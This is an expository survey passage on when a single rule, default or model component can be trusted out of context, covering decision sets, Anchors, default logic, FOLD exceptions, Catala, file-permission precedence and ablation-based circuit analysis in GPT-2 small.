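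Siala and colleagues ran their check on decision sets from two rule-learning programs, Orange and Boomer.

| | Orange | Boomer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision sets | 127 | 180 |
| Sets that exceeded the one-hour limit | 12 | 16 |
| Average number of rules | 175 | 97 |
| Pairs with different predictions that overlap | 50% | 99% |

The figure for Boomer is less alarming than it looks because, as Siala and colleagues point out, Boomer relies on overlap by design. It uses *boosting*, which combines many weak rules into an accurate model. Each rule adds to a running score and is not meant to settle a case alone. The Boomer sets also had 49 distinct outcomes on average, which suggests that the count includes rules that merely add different amounts to a score. Quoting one of these rules as the reason for a decision would still be a mistake. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva study how to compute sufficient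 reasons for such models in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*.

That excuse does not apply to Orange, but its 50% is a share of pairs of rules, not of inputs. Two rules count as overlapping if any possible input matches both, even if no such person exists. Short rules overlap easily because conditions such as "smoker" and "age ≥ 60" don't exclude each other, and the longest rule in an Orange set had only about three conditions on average. The background facts in these experiments covered only values of the same feature, so the solver could also have counted combinations of features that never occur in reality.

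*Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of real inputs that match rules for more than one class. CFIRE explains a trained model, here a small neural network, by building a separate group of rules for each class. When rules for different classes match the same input, CFIRE uses the one that was most accurate on the data used to build the rules. The measurement covers test inputs for 700 networks on 14 tasks, with three ways of identifying important features. For every input that matches rules for more than one class, at least one of those rules gives the wrong answer when read alone.

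The average share ranged from 1.9% on a wine dataset to 88.4% on a dataset of radar signals, depending on the task and on how CFIRE identified important features. The rule sets with the 88.4% share had only 2.4 rules on average, so even a short rule set can have a high share. On a credit dataset, the share was 79% with one way of identifying important features and about 30% with the other two.

### Ways to avoid conflicts

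To reduce ambiguity, Müller and colleagues count how often each rule decides the outcome and remove the rules that do so least often. Removing only the rules that never decided an outcome cut the share of ambiguous inputs by 5% to 21% on average, relative to the original share. When they allowed a small loss of accuracy, the cut was 32% to 47%, and performance on new data hardly changed. On one dataset, however, 30% to 50% of inputs remained ambiguous.

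Another approach is to write rules for only one outcome, as in the lists that Goessling and Kang studied, so that no two rules can conflict. But Yu and colleagues note that explaining the opposite outcome then requires negating every rule in the set.

Yang and van Leeuwen also keep rules for several outcomes, but in their method a flight that matches both delay rules gets the delay rate among all flights that match *either* rule. Suppose 720 of the 1,000 flights that match the snow rule are late, as are 1,400 of the 4,000 that match the evening rule and 140 of the 200 that match both. Then 1,980 of the 4,800 flights that match at least one rule are late, so the forecast for a snowy evening flight from a hub is 41%.

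The rules are unranked, and each is true of all the flights it covers. But 41% matches neither printed figure and is far from the 70% of snowy evening flights that were actually late. Yang and van Leeuwen prove that overlapping rules with dissimilar probabilities make a model's predictions worse in this way, so a learning method that optimizes for good predictions will tend to avoid them. A rule is therefore safer to read alone when the rules that overlap with it have similar probabilities.

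### Anchors

Some rules describe a single prediction and were never part of a set. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced a method that explains one prediction of any model with one rule, called an *anchor*. If a model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor might be that the sentence contains "not" and "bad". A rule A is an anchor for an input x if x satisfies A and

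P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A) ≥ 0.95

where f is the model and z is a randomly altered version of x. In other words, the prediction stays the same at least 95% of the time when everything outside the rule varies. The method builds rules by adding one condition at a time, estimates their precision by querying the model, and picks the anchor that applies most widely. Since it estimates precision from samples, the 95% holds only with high probability.

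Anchors were designed to be read alone, and the evidence that this works is fairly good. Ribeiro and colleagues applied individual anchors to new cases from three datasets. The anchors' predictions matched the model's between 93.4% and 99.7% of the time on average, depending on the model and dataset, so their average misreading share was below 7%. However, each anchor covered only 1% to 29% of cases.

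In a study with 26 students, those who saw one anchor for a model of people's incomes made predictions in 43% of new cases and were right every time. Students who saw one explanation from LIME, an earlier method that assigns a weight to each feature, made predictions in 89% of cases and were right 68% of the time. With two anchors, accuracy fell to 87%, about the same as with two LIME explanations. The study did not test whether conflicts between anchors contributed to the fall.

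Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that two anchors with different predictions could apply to the same input, but consider this unlikely because anchors have high precision and because, when a user wants to see several, a selection procedure favours those with little overlap. Siala and colleagues tested this by repeating the original experiments with four types of model on three datasets. They generated anchors for all the validation data and ran their overlap check without the selection procedure.

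Siala and colleagues found conflicts in all twelve combinations, affecting from 0.25% to 9.38% of pairs with different predictions. For a neural network that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, 597 anchors formed 3,212 conflicting pairs, so the average anchor conflicted with about eleven others. One anchor for this network predicts a low income for people aged 28 or under who work in the private sector in an occupation classed as "other" and have no capital gains or losses. Another predicts a high income for married people with a master's degree. A married 27-year-old with a master's degree, such a job and no capital gains or losses matches both.

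These conflicts can occur even when each anchor has 95% precision. The model gives each person only one prediction, so everyone who matches two conflicting anchors is an exception to one of them. If each anchor covers 1,000 people from the same population and is right about at least 950, the two have at most 100 exceptions between them, so at most 100 people can match both. Conflicting pairs can therefore be common even if few people match both anchors in any given pair. A married 27-year-old with a master's degree who sees only one of the two anchors cannot tell that they are among the exceptions.

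Other methods that produce a rule for each prediction have the same problem. Many of them fit a rule to the model's behaviour near one input but don't show how far from that input the rule holds. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, note that such rules can contradict one another even when each is valid locally. Their measure of contradiction counts only overlaps that contain real data, whereas a SAT solver can also report empty ones. When two rules conflict, their method uses the cases on which the rules disagree to add a condition to the overly general one. Across six datasets, this lowered the contradiction score by only about 11% on average and left accuracy almost unchanged.

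## Default rules, exceptions and precedence

Rules in a learned decision set usually conflict by accident. In other systems, people write general rules that they know are wrong in some cases. Such a rule is a *default rule*, which holds unless an exception applies, and the exception may be written several lines or several pages away. (A decision set's default outcome is a different thing.) A method of *precedence* settles conflicts between such rules, as tie-breaking does in a decision set.

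### Reiter's default logic

The standard example of a default rule is that birds fly, with exceptions such as penguins, ostriches and fledglings. Reiter (1978), in *On Reasoning by Default*, explains why such a rule is hard to express in ordinary logic. The statements "all birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" contradict one another if any penguins exist. We can avoid the contradiction by putting the exceptions into the rule: "if x is a bird, and not a penguin, and not an ostrich, and so on, then x flies". But if all we know about Tweety is that she is a bird, we can't conclude that she flies, because we can't prove that she isn't one of the exceptions.

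Reiter's solution was to replace "is not a penguin" with "cannot be shown to be a penguin". He developed this into a full logic in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979), a technical report that became a journal article in 1980. In his notation, the default about birds is

bird(x) : M ¬penguin(x) / fly(x)

The condition before the colon must be known to hold. M means "it is consistent to believe that", ¬ means "not", and the conclusion follows the slash. Tweety is a bird, and nothing we know implies that she is a penguin, so we conclude that she flies. If we later learn that she is a penguin, the middle condition fails and we withdraw the conclusion. In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion that already followed. Reiter therefore treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn.

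"Birds fly" misleads when read alone because it seems to include penguins. The full rule, "birds fly unless they are penguins", can also mislead, because whether it applies depends on the information the system has and not only on what is true. If a database lists Polly as a bird and nobody has entered that she is a penguin, the system concludes that she flies. A reader who sees the condition "bird and not penguin" may assume that somebody checked whether Polly is a penguin, just as a reader may take "no recorded allergy" to mean "no allergy".

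Reiter's airline timetable example shows when it is safe to conclude that something doesn't exist because it isn't listed. A timetable lists only the flights that exist. If it shows no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York, travellers conclude that there isn't one. Reiter calls this the closed-world assumption and points out that it presumes perfect knowledge of the subject. Someone who reads a single rule, sees no exceptions and concludes that there are none is making the same assumption after reading only part of the rules.

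A conclusion is also harder to correct without the default assumptions behind it. Reiter imagines a travel consultant who assumes that a client will leave from Palo Alto, plans the whole trip, and then learns that the client is starting from Los Angeles. Only the first leg and perhaps the last need to change, but the consultant has to know which parts of the plan relied on the assumption. Reiter suggests storing each derived fact with the default assumptions that support it.

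### Defaults that conflict

Rules in default logic can also clash, as with the defaults "if A cannot be proved, conclude B" and "if B cannot be proved, conclude A". If we apply the first default first, we get B, which blocks the second. If we start with the second, we get A instead. Reiter considers this unacceptable and asks that a set of defaults give the same conclusions in whatever order we derive them.

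Prioritised default logic deals with such conflicts by ranking the defaults. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes it as default logic with a strict partial order, so some pairs of defaults may be unranked. Suppose "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" are separate defaults. Polly the penguin matches both, and the system concludes that she doesn't fly if the penguin default ranks higher. If the two are unranked, the conflict remains.

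The ranking can also come from the rules themselves. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) proposes preferring the more specific default when two defaults give different answers. All penguins are birds, but not all birds are penguins, so the penguin default takes precedence without an explicit ranking. To see this, a reader needs both rules and needs to know how penguins and birds are related.

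The general rule's line then no longer includes its exception, as in a ranked decision set. For example, the line is "birds fly" rather than "birds fly unless they are penguins".

### Learned rules with exceptions

The FOLD family of programs learns default rules from examples. Shakerin (2019), in *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models*, works through a very small case. Tweety and Et are birds that fly. Kitty is a cat, Polly is a penguin, and neither of them flies. FOLD starts with a rule on which everything flies, then adds the condition that best separates the fliers from the others, which is being a bird. That excludes Kitty but not Polly, and no further condition helps. FOLD then swaps the two groups, so that Polly becomes the example to cover, and runs the same procedure again. It finds "penguin" and stores it under a new name, ab0, where "ab"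 stands for abnormal. The result is

```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and "not" means "cannot be shown", as in Reiter's logic.

The first line shows that exceptions exist but not what they are, since ab0 is a name the program generates. By itself, the line claims very little: "birds fly unless ab0" is true even in a world where no bird flies, provided that ab0 covers every bird. A benchmark called *ABD* (2026) illustrates the same problem. It gives AI models rules such as "things with property P normally have property Q, unless they are abnormal", along with a few small worlds in which every relevant fact is known, and asks them to write a formula for "abnormal". According to the instructions, a formula true of everything is valid, because nothing can break a rule that has an exception for everything. The benchmark therefore favors formulas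 that make few objects abnormal.

Exceptions can be common in rules from the FOLD family, so a reader who ignores "not ab0(X)" may be misled. *FOLD-RM* (Wang, Shakerin and Gupta, 2022) extends the method to problems with more than two outcomes. Its program starts looking for exceptions once the main part of a rule covers at most half as many wrong examples as right ones. There can be fifty exceptions for every hundred correct examples, so someone who reads only the main part could be wrong about a third of the matching examples used to fit the rule.

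A reader who looks up an exception may still need time to work out what the rule requires. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a record belongs to class 2 if its condition is s, unless an exception called ab5 applies. The program says ab5 applies when the steel value is not r *and* the enamelability value is not 2. The rule therefore outputs class 2 if the condition is s and either the steel value is r or the enamelability value is 2. The exception in effect adds a requirement, but the reader has to negate both parts of ab5 to see it.

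FOLD learns exceptions by calling itself, so exceptions can have their own exceptions. For example, a loan program might have three rules. The first approves applicants with a steady income unless ab0 applies. Under the second, ab0 applies if the applicant missed a payment, unless ab1 applies. Under the third, ab1 applies if the bank's error caused the missed payment. Someone who reads only the first rule would expect an applicant with a steady income who missed a payment because of the bank's error to get a loan. Someone who reads the first two would expect a rejection, and someone who reads all three would expect a loan.

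Explanations of single cases can have the same weakness. Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, use a FOLD program to correct other models' uncertain predictions on medical data. One explanation, for a 60-year-old in a heart-disease dataset, lists why the label "absent" does not hold, including that the patient's age "should be greater than 66". Quoted alone, this suggests that older people are less likely to have heart disease. In the explanation, the age condition comes second in a sentence about the type of chest pain.

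### The cost of writing exceptions out

We could replace every "not ab" with the conditions it stands for, so that each rule can be read on its own. Wang and colleagues note that a fully expanded program would have many more rules. The number depends on the form of the exceptions. An exception with one condition only lengthens the rule, as in "bird, not a penguin, not an ostrich". An exception with two conditions splits the rule in two, because a case avoids the exception by failing either condition. The steel rule becomes one rule for steel r and another for enamelability 2.

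If a default has k separate exceptions with m conditions each, the expansion needs one rule for every way of failing one condition from each exception:

number of rules = m × m × … × m = mᵏ

A default rule and ten exceptions with two conditions each take eleven lines, but they expand into 1,024 rules when written so that each can be read alone. Simplification may remove some of these rules, but making each one clear helps readers little if there are too many to read.

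The numbers grow this fast only if every rule must be a plain list of conditions joined by "and". If a display may also use "or" and brackets, the full condition for this default fits in one expression containing its main condition and the twenty conditions from the exceptions. Expanding a single rule when someone asks about it therefore takes much less space than expanding the whole program.

By contrast, Shakerin reports that a version of FOLD learned 6 rules on a census dataset used to predict who earns over $50,000, while an older program called Aleph learned nearly 130 and was less accurate. The difference can't be attributed to exceptions alone, because this version of FOLD also used LIME to select the relevant features. Programs with exceptions can also be long. FOLD-RM needed 186 rules on average to tell varieties of dry bean apart and 219 to recognise handwritten digits.

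FOLD-RM's rules are also ordered, like those of a decision list, so a rule can depend both on its exceptions and on the lines above it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a four-line program about animals' habitats. In words, its lines are:

1. Mammals live on land, unless ab1 applies.
2. Fish live in water.
3. Whales live in water.
4. The exception ab1 covers whales.

They then rewrite the program so that the order no longer matters. The four lines become seven, and the rule about whales now reads

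```
habitat(X,water) :- habitat_3(X), not habitat_2(X), not habitat_1(X).
```

This line is correct anywhere in the program, but it no longer mentions whales, which shows that a rewrite that removes one kind of dependence can add another. The original, "whales live in water", was easy to understand and happened to be safe to quote, because the exception in the first rule already rules out whales living on land.

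### A tax rate in separate articles

Laws that define taxes and benefits have the same structure. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) uses a simplified income tax as an example. The base rate is 20%, but households with an income of $10,000 or less pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. In real legislation, the base rate and the exceptions are often in separate articles. A family with three children and an income of $100,000 that reads only the article with the base rate will expect to pay $20,000, but it owes $15,000.

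Merigoux and colleagues designed the programming language Catala for laws of this kind, and based it on prioritised default logic. Its core contains *default terms*, which list the exceptions, then a condition, then the value to use if no exception applies. Goutagny and colleagues write the tax rate as

⟨ income ≤ $10,000 :- 10%, children ≥ 3 :- 15% | true :- 20% ⟩

Here the value follows the ":-", and "true" means the base rate needs no condition. Catala evaluates the exceptions first. If none applies, it uses the base value. If exactly one applies, it uses that exception's value. If more than one applies, it reports a conflict.

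| Household | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000, one child | None | 20% |
| $9,000, one child | Low income | 10% |
| $100,000, three children | Large household | 15% |
| $9,000, three children | Both | Conflict error |

Both exceptions are accurate statements of the law, but each misleads the last household, because the law as written gives it no rate. Catala reports the conflict even if both exceptions would set the same rate. This is stricter than a decision set, where overlapping rules cause no problem if they agree. Goutagny and colleagues want lawyers rather than programmers to make choices about what a law means, and an error forces someone to make this one openly. A tie-breaking method would have produced a rate without anyone noticing that the law doesn't set one.

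Suppose the lawyers decide that low income takes precedence. The programmer can then make it an exception to the exception:

⟨ ⟨ income ≤ $10,000 :- 10% | children ≥ 3 :- 15% ⟩ | true :- 20% ⟩

The household with $9,000 and three children now pays 10%. The rule "Households with three or more children pay 15%" has become a default with its own exception, although its wording hasn't changed.

Real statutes can reverse the answer several times. Merigoux and colleagues go through Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which covers profit from selling a home. Suppose a married couple makes a $400,000 profit on a house they have owned and lived in for long enough, but they used the section's tax exclusion for another sale last year.

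| Latest paragraph read | What it adds | Profit the couple would expect to be taxed |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Profit from selling a main home does not count as income | $0 |
| (b)(1) | The exclusion is limited to $250,000 | $150,000 |
| (b)(2)(A) | For certain married couples, the limit is $500,000 | $0 |
| (b)(3) | The exclusion does not apply if the sellers used it in the previous two years | $400,000 |

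Paragraph (2)(A) refers ahead to paragraph (3), but a reader who stops at (2)(A) can't tell what paragraph (3) requires. The couple are as wrong after reading three paragraphs as they were after one, so reading more of the statute doesn't steadily bring them closer to the right answer.

An excerpt from the top of a decision list never leaves out exceptions to the rules it contains, because the exceptions come first. Merigoux and colleagues point out that programmers also usually put the most specific cases first and a catch-all last, whereas statutes start with the general case. The top of a statute is therefore the part most likely to have exceptions that appear later.

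Catala is designed to keep the order of the law. Programmers write each piece of code beside the article it implements, and the compiler combines the pieces, so a lawyer can check each piece against its article. Merigoux and colleagues found a mistake in the official program for French family benefits while translating the rules into Catala. But a single piece of Catala code is as incomplete as the article next to it. The language ensures that the computer accounts for every exception, but human readers still have to find the exceptions themselves. Tools can now help by generating test cases that expose conflicts.

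### Which rule wins

File permissions are a good place to study precedence because ordinary computer users have to deal with conflicting rules. Each rule allows or denies a person or group some action, such as reading, on a file or folder. *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) lists four common ways to settle conflicts. Under each of them, some rules can never be overridden, so those rules are safe to read alone.

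| Method | Which rule wins | Rules that can be read alone |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The rule for the narrower group, folder or file | A rule for one person and one file |
| Deny | Any rule that denies access | Every "deny" rule |
| Order | The rule that comes first in the ranking | The first rule |
| Recency | The rule that someone set most recently | The latest rule |

A majority vote, which Reeder and colleagues also mention, offers no such guarantee, because enough opposing rules can outvote any single one.

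So a reader who knows the precedence method can tell which fragments to trust without seeing the other rules. But systems often combine methods. In the version of Windows that Reeder and colleagues studied, "deny" wins when two rules name different people or groups but the same file. When the rules concern different levels of the folder tree, the rule for the narrower file or folder wins. "Lance may not read the Admin folder" therefore loses to a rule that lets Lance's group read one spreadsheet inside it. Someone who has learned that "deny" beats "allow" in Windows will get this case wrong.

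### The file-permission study

Reeder and colleagues tested an alternative method that uses specificity wherever it can settle the conflict and falls back on "deny" where it can't. They recruited 54 students from technical subjects, all daily computer users and none with experience as a system administrator. The students played a teaching assistant who looks after the file server of a music department, with roughly 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. Each student worked in one of three conditions, with 18 students in each:

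- a grid display with the specificity method;
- the same grid with the Windows method;
- the standard Windows display with the Windows method.

The grid has people and groups along the top and files down the side. Coloured squares show the *effective permissions*, the results after the system has resolved all conflicts between rules, with green for allowed and red for denied. The standard display lists the rules for one person or group at a time, and seeing the effective permissions takes three mouse clicks. In training, an experimenter told the students that effective permissions can differ from the rules, but did not explain how the system resolves conflicts.

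In one task, Jana, a teaching assistant, needs to read and change a file but can't open it, because she belongs to one group that is allowed access and another that is denied it. Many students using the standard display added a rule that allowed Jana access, saw her name with "allow" ticked, and assumed they had finished. The rule they saw was accurate, but Jana still couldn't open the file, because under the Windows method the group's "deny" rule overrode it. That "deny" rule was visible only to someone who selected the group.

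The Kent task is the reverse. An instructor has demoted Kent from teaching assistant to student, so he should lose access to the gradebook. He has personal "allow" rules, and the student group has a "deny" rule. Under the Windows method, moving Kent into the student group is enough to block his access. Under specificity, his personal rules still override the group's rule, and he can keep reading and changing the grades until somebody notices.

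Of the six conflict tasks, two came out right by default under each method, and two, Jana and Pablo, came out right under neither. The table gives the share of students who completed each task correctly.

| Task | Method that gives the right result by default | Grid, specificity | Grid, Windows method | Standard Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | Specificity | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Lance | Specificity | 94% | 39% | 0% |
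| Kent | Windows | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Adria | Windows | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| Jana | Neither | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo | Neither | 72% | 22% | 39% |
| All six | | 70.4% | 41.7% | 33.3% |

Comparing the two grid conditions isolates the effect of the precedence method. Changing it from the Windows method to specificity raised overall accuracy by about 29 percentage points. For Jana, the change protected readers from the misleading rule "Jana: allow" and raised accuracy from 11% to 89%, because students could now click on her red squares and turn them green. For Kent, it exposed readers to another misleading rule, "students: deny", and lowered accuracy from 88% to 50%.

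The two conditions with the Windows method differ only in the display. Overall accuracy was about 8 points higher with the grid (41.7%) than with the standard display (33.3%). Reeder and colleagues attribute the improvement to the grid but report no significance test for it. If we treat the 108 attempts in each condition as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the gain may be due to chance. The grid seems to have helped with Kent (88% against 78%) and hurt with Jana (11% against 44%). The Jana figures represent two students against eight, so that gap could be chance as well. Alternatively, the grid may have encouraged people to click on Jana's squares, which achieves nothing under the Windows method, where the squares stay red.

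In *More than skin deep*, the conference version of the study, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2011) conclude that small changes in how rules combine can affect usability in ways that no interface can correct. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that precedence matters, because they tried only one alternative display and could not build the fourth combination, the standard display with specificity. That combination would have shown whether the grid helps more under one method than under the other.

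The overall figures also depend on the choice of tasks. Reeder and colleagues balanced the tasks so that neither method had an advantage by default, but they had no data on how often each kind of task occurs in practice. For an administrator who mostly removes people's access, the Kent result matters more than the average.

Another difficulty in applying the study to explanations of AI systems is that it tested people who write rules, not people who inspect a model. To succeed, a student had to notice the conflict, find a way to fix it and avoid changing anyone else's access. In the Jana task under the Windows method, the only fixes were to remove Jana from a group or change the rule for the whole group, and either could affect more than this one file. Some students who failed with the grid may have understood that Jana had no access. An auditor who only had to say whether Jana could open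 the file might do much better with the grid, which shows the answer in colour.

### How people revise their conclusions

In a psychology experiment, Byrne (1989), *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, tested whether people still accept a simple inference when they see another condition. *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, by Cariani and Rips, describes that experiment and later ones like it. Given "if she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" and "she has an essay to write", almost everyone in Byrne's study concluded that she will study late in the library. When the premises also included "if the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 38% did. In later experiments, about half typically did.

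The effect depends on what the extra sentence is about. "If it was raining, Alicia got wet" loses support when people also read "if Alicia forgot her umbrella, Alicia got wet", which suggests that rain alone might not be enough. It loses almost none when the extra sentence is "if she fell into the pond, Alicia got wet", which only adds another way of getting wet. According to Cariani and Rips, people who read the first sentence think of typical rain, and mentioning an umbrella makes them also consider situations where rain does not make Alicia wet.

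Sentences like the one about the pond affect a different inference. After reading about the pond, people who know that Alicia got wet are less inclined to conclude that it was raining. Cariani and Rips warn that there is much less data on this backward inference. Someone makes it by mistake when they see one rule for a diagnosis and assume it is the only way to reach that diagnosis. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) models the backward inference as itself a default, which people make until something counts against it.

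*Causal conditionals and counterfactuals* comes closest to comparing a fragment with the same words in context. Participants read a counterfactual conditional (roughly, "if this had happened, that would have happened") either in isolation or in a story that contained counterexamples. They drew the straightforward inference 86% of the time in isolation and 49% in the story. Each group had only about twenty people, but the difference is large.

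These results are more encouraging than those of the Stanford study, in which students overlooked the earlier rules of a decision list that was in full view. Byrne's participants read only a few short sentences, with the extra condition right beside the rule it affected, whereas the Stanford students had to find the relevant rules further up the list and negate them. People may readily use an exception when it is printed next to the rule, but neither experiment tested distance directly.

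If "the library is closed" is the exception, Reiter's default logic still supports the conclusion that she will study late, because nothing shows that the library is closed. Most of Byrne's participants were more cautious and rejected that conclusion. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a default conclusion is only provisional and the participants were judging whether something followed. But it suggests that some readers may ignore a bare "not ab0(X)", while others may stop trusting the rule.

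Readers can sometimes supply the exceptions themselves. Cariani and Rips cite experiments in which people who saw only the plain conditional accepted fewer inferences when counterexamples came easily to mind, although the results varied more than in studies that also showed the extra condition. Most people who read "birds fly" can think of penguins, but few could guess which values of steel and enamelability make a record an exception to a rule that a program learned from a table.

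## Circuit components that depend on one another

Unlike a written rule, an attention head comes without even an incomplete statement of when it applies, so researchers have to find out what it does by experiment, usually by ablating it. This gives a single number, which describes how much the head matters only while every other component is working normally. If other components change, the same head may matter far more, or not at all.

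### Two components, three results

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways for components to combine, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. They illustrate the gates with a tiny transformer that has two attention heads, A₁ and A₂. Each head outputs a fixed number, and ablating a head sets its number to zero. The next step, B, receives the sum of the two numbers, x, and transforms it in one of three ways:

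AND: B = ReLU(x − 1)

OR: B = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ADDER: B = ReLU(x)

Each head outputs 1, except that A₂ outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. In the AND gate, x is 2 when both heads work, so B is 1. Ablating either head reduces x to 1 and B to 0. The table gives B in every case.

| Gate | Both heads working | A₁ ablated | A₂ ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
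| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR gate, ablating either head alone changes nothing, but ablating both removes the output. Someone who reads only "ablating A₁ has no effect" will conclude that A₁ is idle. Adding the same result for A₂ is even more misleading, because neither head then seems to matter, although together they produce the whole output.

In the AND gate, ablating either head removes the whole output. Each result suggests that the ablated head produces the output by itself, and the two effects add up to 2 even though the whole output is only 1. The separate effects (1 and 1.5) add up to the joint effect (2.5) only in the ADDER gate, so that is the only gate where we can safely read each result alone.

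The effect of ablating A₁ therefore depends on the state of A₂. In the AND gate, it is 1 if A₂ is working and 0 if it isn't. In the OR gate, it is 0 if A₂ is working and 1 if it isn't. In the ADDER gate, it is 1 either way. An ordinary ablation experiment reports only the value with A₂ working. To measure what it leaves out, we can compute

interaction = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating A₁ − effect of ablating A₂

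The interaction is −1 for the AND gate, +1 for the OR gate and 0 for the ADDER gate. Single ablations understate the components' joint effect when the interaction is positive and overstate it when the interaction is negative. With more components, three or more can also interact. Ten components have 1,023 combinations to ablate, and 26 have about 67 million, so researchers need a shortcut.

### What search methods miss

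One shortcut is to run the experiment in both directions. For example, the original sentence might begin "When Mary and John went to the store" and stop just as John is giving someone a drink, while in the corrupted version Alice gives the drink. *Noising* runs the model on the original sentence and replaces one activation with its value from the corrupted one. *Denoising* runs the model on the corrupted sentence and restores one activation to its original value. Noising measures the effect of A₁ while A₂ is working, and denoising measures it while A₂ is not.

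Chen and colleagues use this to sort the connections between components. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising detects it, to an OR gate if only denoising does, and to an ADDER gate if both do.

Most methods that search for circuits automatically use noising alone, so they find AND and ADDER gates but miss some or all of each OR gate. How much they miss depends on the method:

- ACDC tests connections one at a time and permanently removes those that make little difference. At an OR gate, it removes whichever connection it tests first, because the other one still works. It then keeps the other, because the output has come to depend on it.
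- EAP uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect while all the others stay intact. Both connections of an OR gate then look unimportant, and it finds neither.
- EdgePruning learns which connections to keep, all at once, under a limit on the circuit's size. It keeps one connection of an OR gate, since a second would take up space and add nothing. The random starting values determine which one.

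A diagram made with ACDC or EdgePruning can therefore show one of two interchangeable heads, with nothing to indicate that there was another.

To check their sorting, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small, a language model. The results were consistent with the three gates. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one at AND gates, but much more at ADDER gates. At OR gates, removing one did little. Circuits found with noising and denoising together were also more complete, in that removing them hurt the model's performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone.

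ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on single ablations. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, while OR gates joined heads with the same function.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting can mislabel connections. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it will include some ADDER connections that the smaller circuit leaves out, and the method will label them AND. They therefore compare circuits of equal size, but equal sizes are not guaranteed to be the right match. The scheme also has no gate for a component that counteracts another, although the GPT-2 small circuit they used for this test contains such components.

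### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described that circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. They measured performance by the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for the right name minus the score for the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

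Wang and colleagues concluded that the model finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. They traced this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Role in this task |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about John to the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that John has occurred before |
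| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from John |
| Name movers | Attend to Mary and raise her score |
| Negative name movers | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | Do little normally, but raise Mary's score if the name movers are missing |

The main name movers are heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer. Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to. In over 95% of cases, the name was among the five tokens whose scores the head raised most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This result supports the description "this head copies names", but the description doesn't explain why the answer is Mary and not John, because the S-inhibition heads determine which name is copied.

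Induction heads do a different job in this circuit than in the simpler repeated-sequence circuit, where they predict the next token. Here they signal that a name has occurred twice, and other heads use the signal to avoid that name. Someone who knows induction heads only from the simpler circuit would expect them to encourage repetition.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model less confident, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes. The backup name movers surprised them more. Ablating one of these backup heads in the intact model changes little, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time would have good reason to leave it out of the circuit.

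Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. A circuit is *faithful* if it does the task as well as the whole model, and *minimal* if every part of it is needed. It is *complete* if it and the model still behave alike after losing the same components, which is a stricter standard than how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for. Their circuit did better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests. It also covers only attention heads, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. Wang and colleagues left the role of those MLPs to later work.

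### Self-repair

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much heads in later layers compensate for ablated name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Ablating all three name movers lowered the average logit difference on the paper's sentences only from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%. Meanwhile, the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

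Ablating the name movers together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects, so someone who saw only the 11% would wrongly think that the name movers hardly matter. The interaction is positive, as in an OR gate, although in a perfect OR gate the individual effects would be zero.

Wang and colleagues still found the name movers because they started with *path patching* rather than ordinary ablation. Path patching changes what a head sends directly to the output but leaves what it sends to later heads unchanged. The backup heads receive their usual input, so they don't take over, and the researchers can measure the name movers' full direct effect. Path patching measures what a head adds to the output, while ablation measures how much the output would change without the head. For a name mover, the first figure is large and the second is small.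 A report that calls either figure "the effect of the head" will mislead readers who take it to mean the other.

The difference may also explain why the name movers form an ADDER gate in Chen and colleagues' diagram, even though backups can replace them. Chen and colleagues cut individual connections, so when they cut a name mover's connection to the output, its connections to later heads remain.

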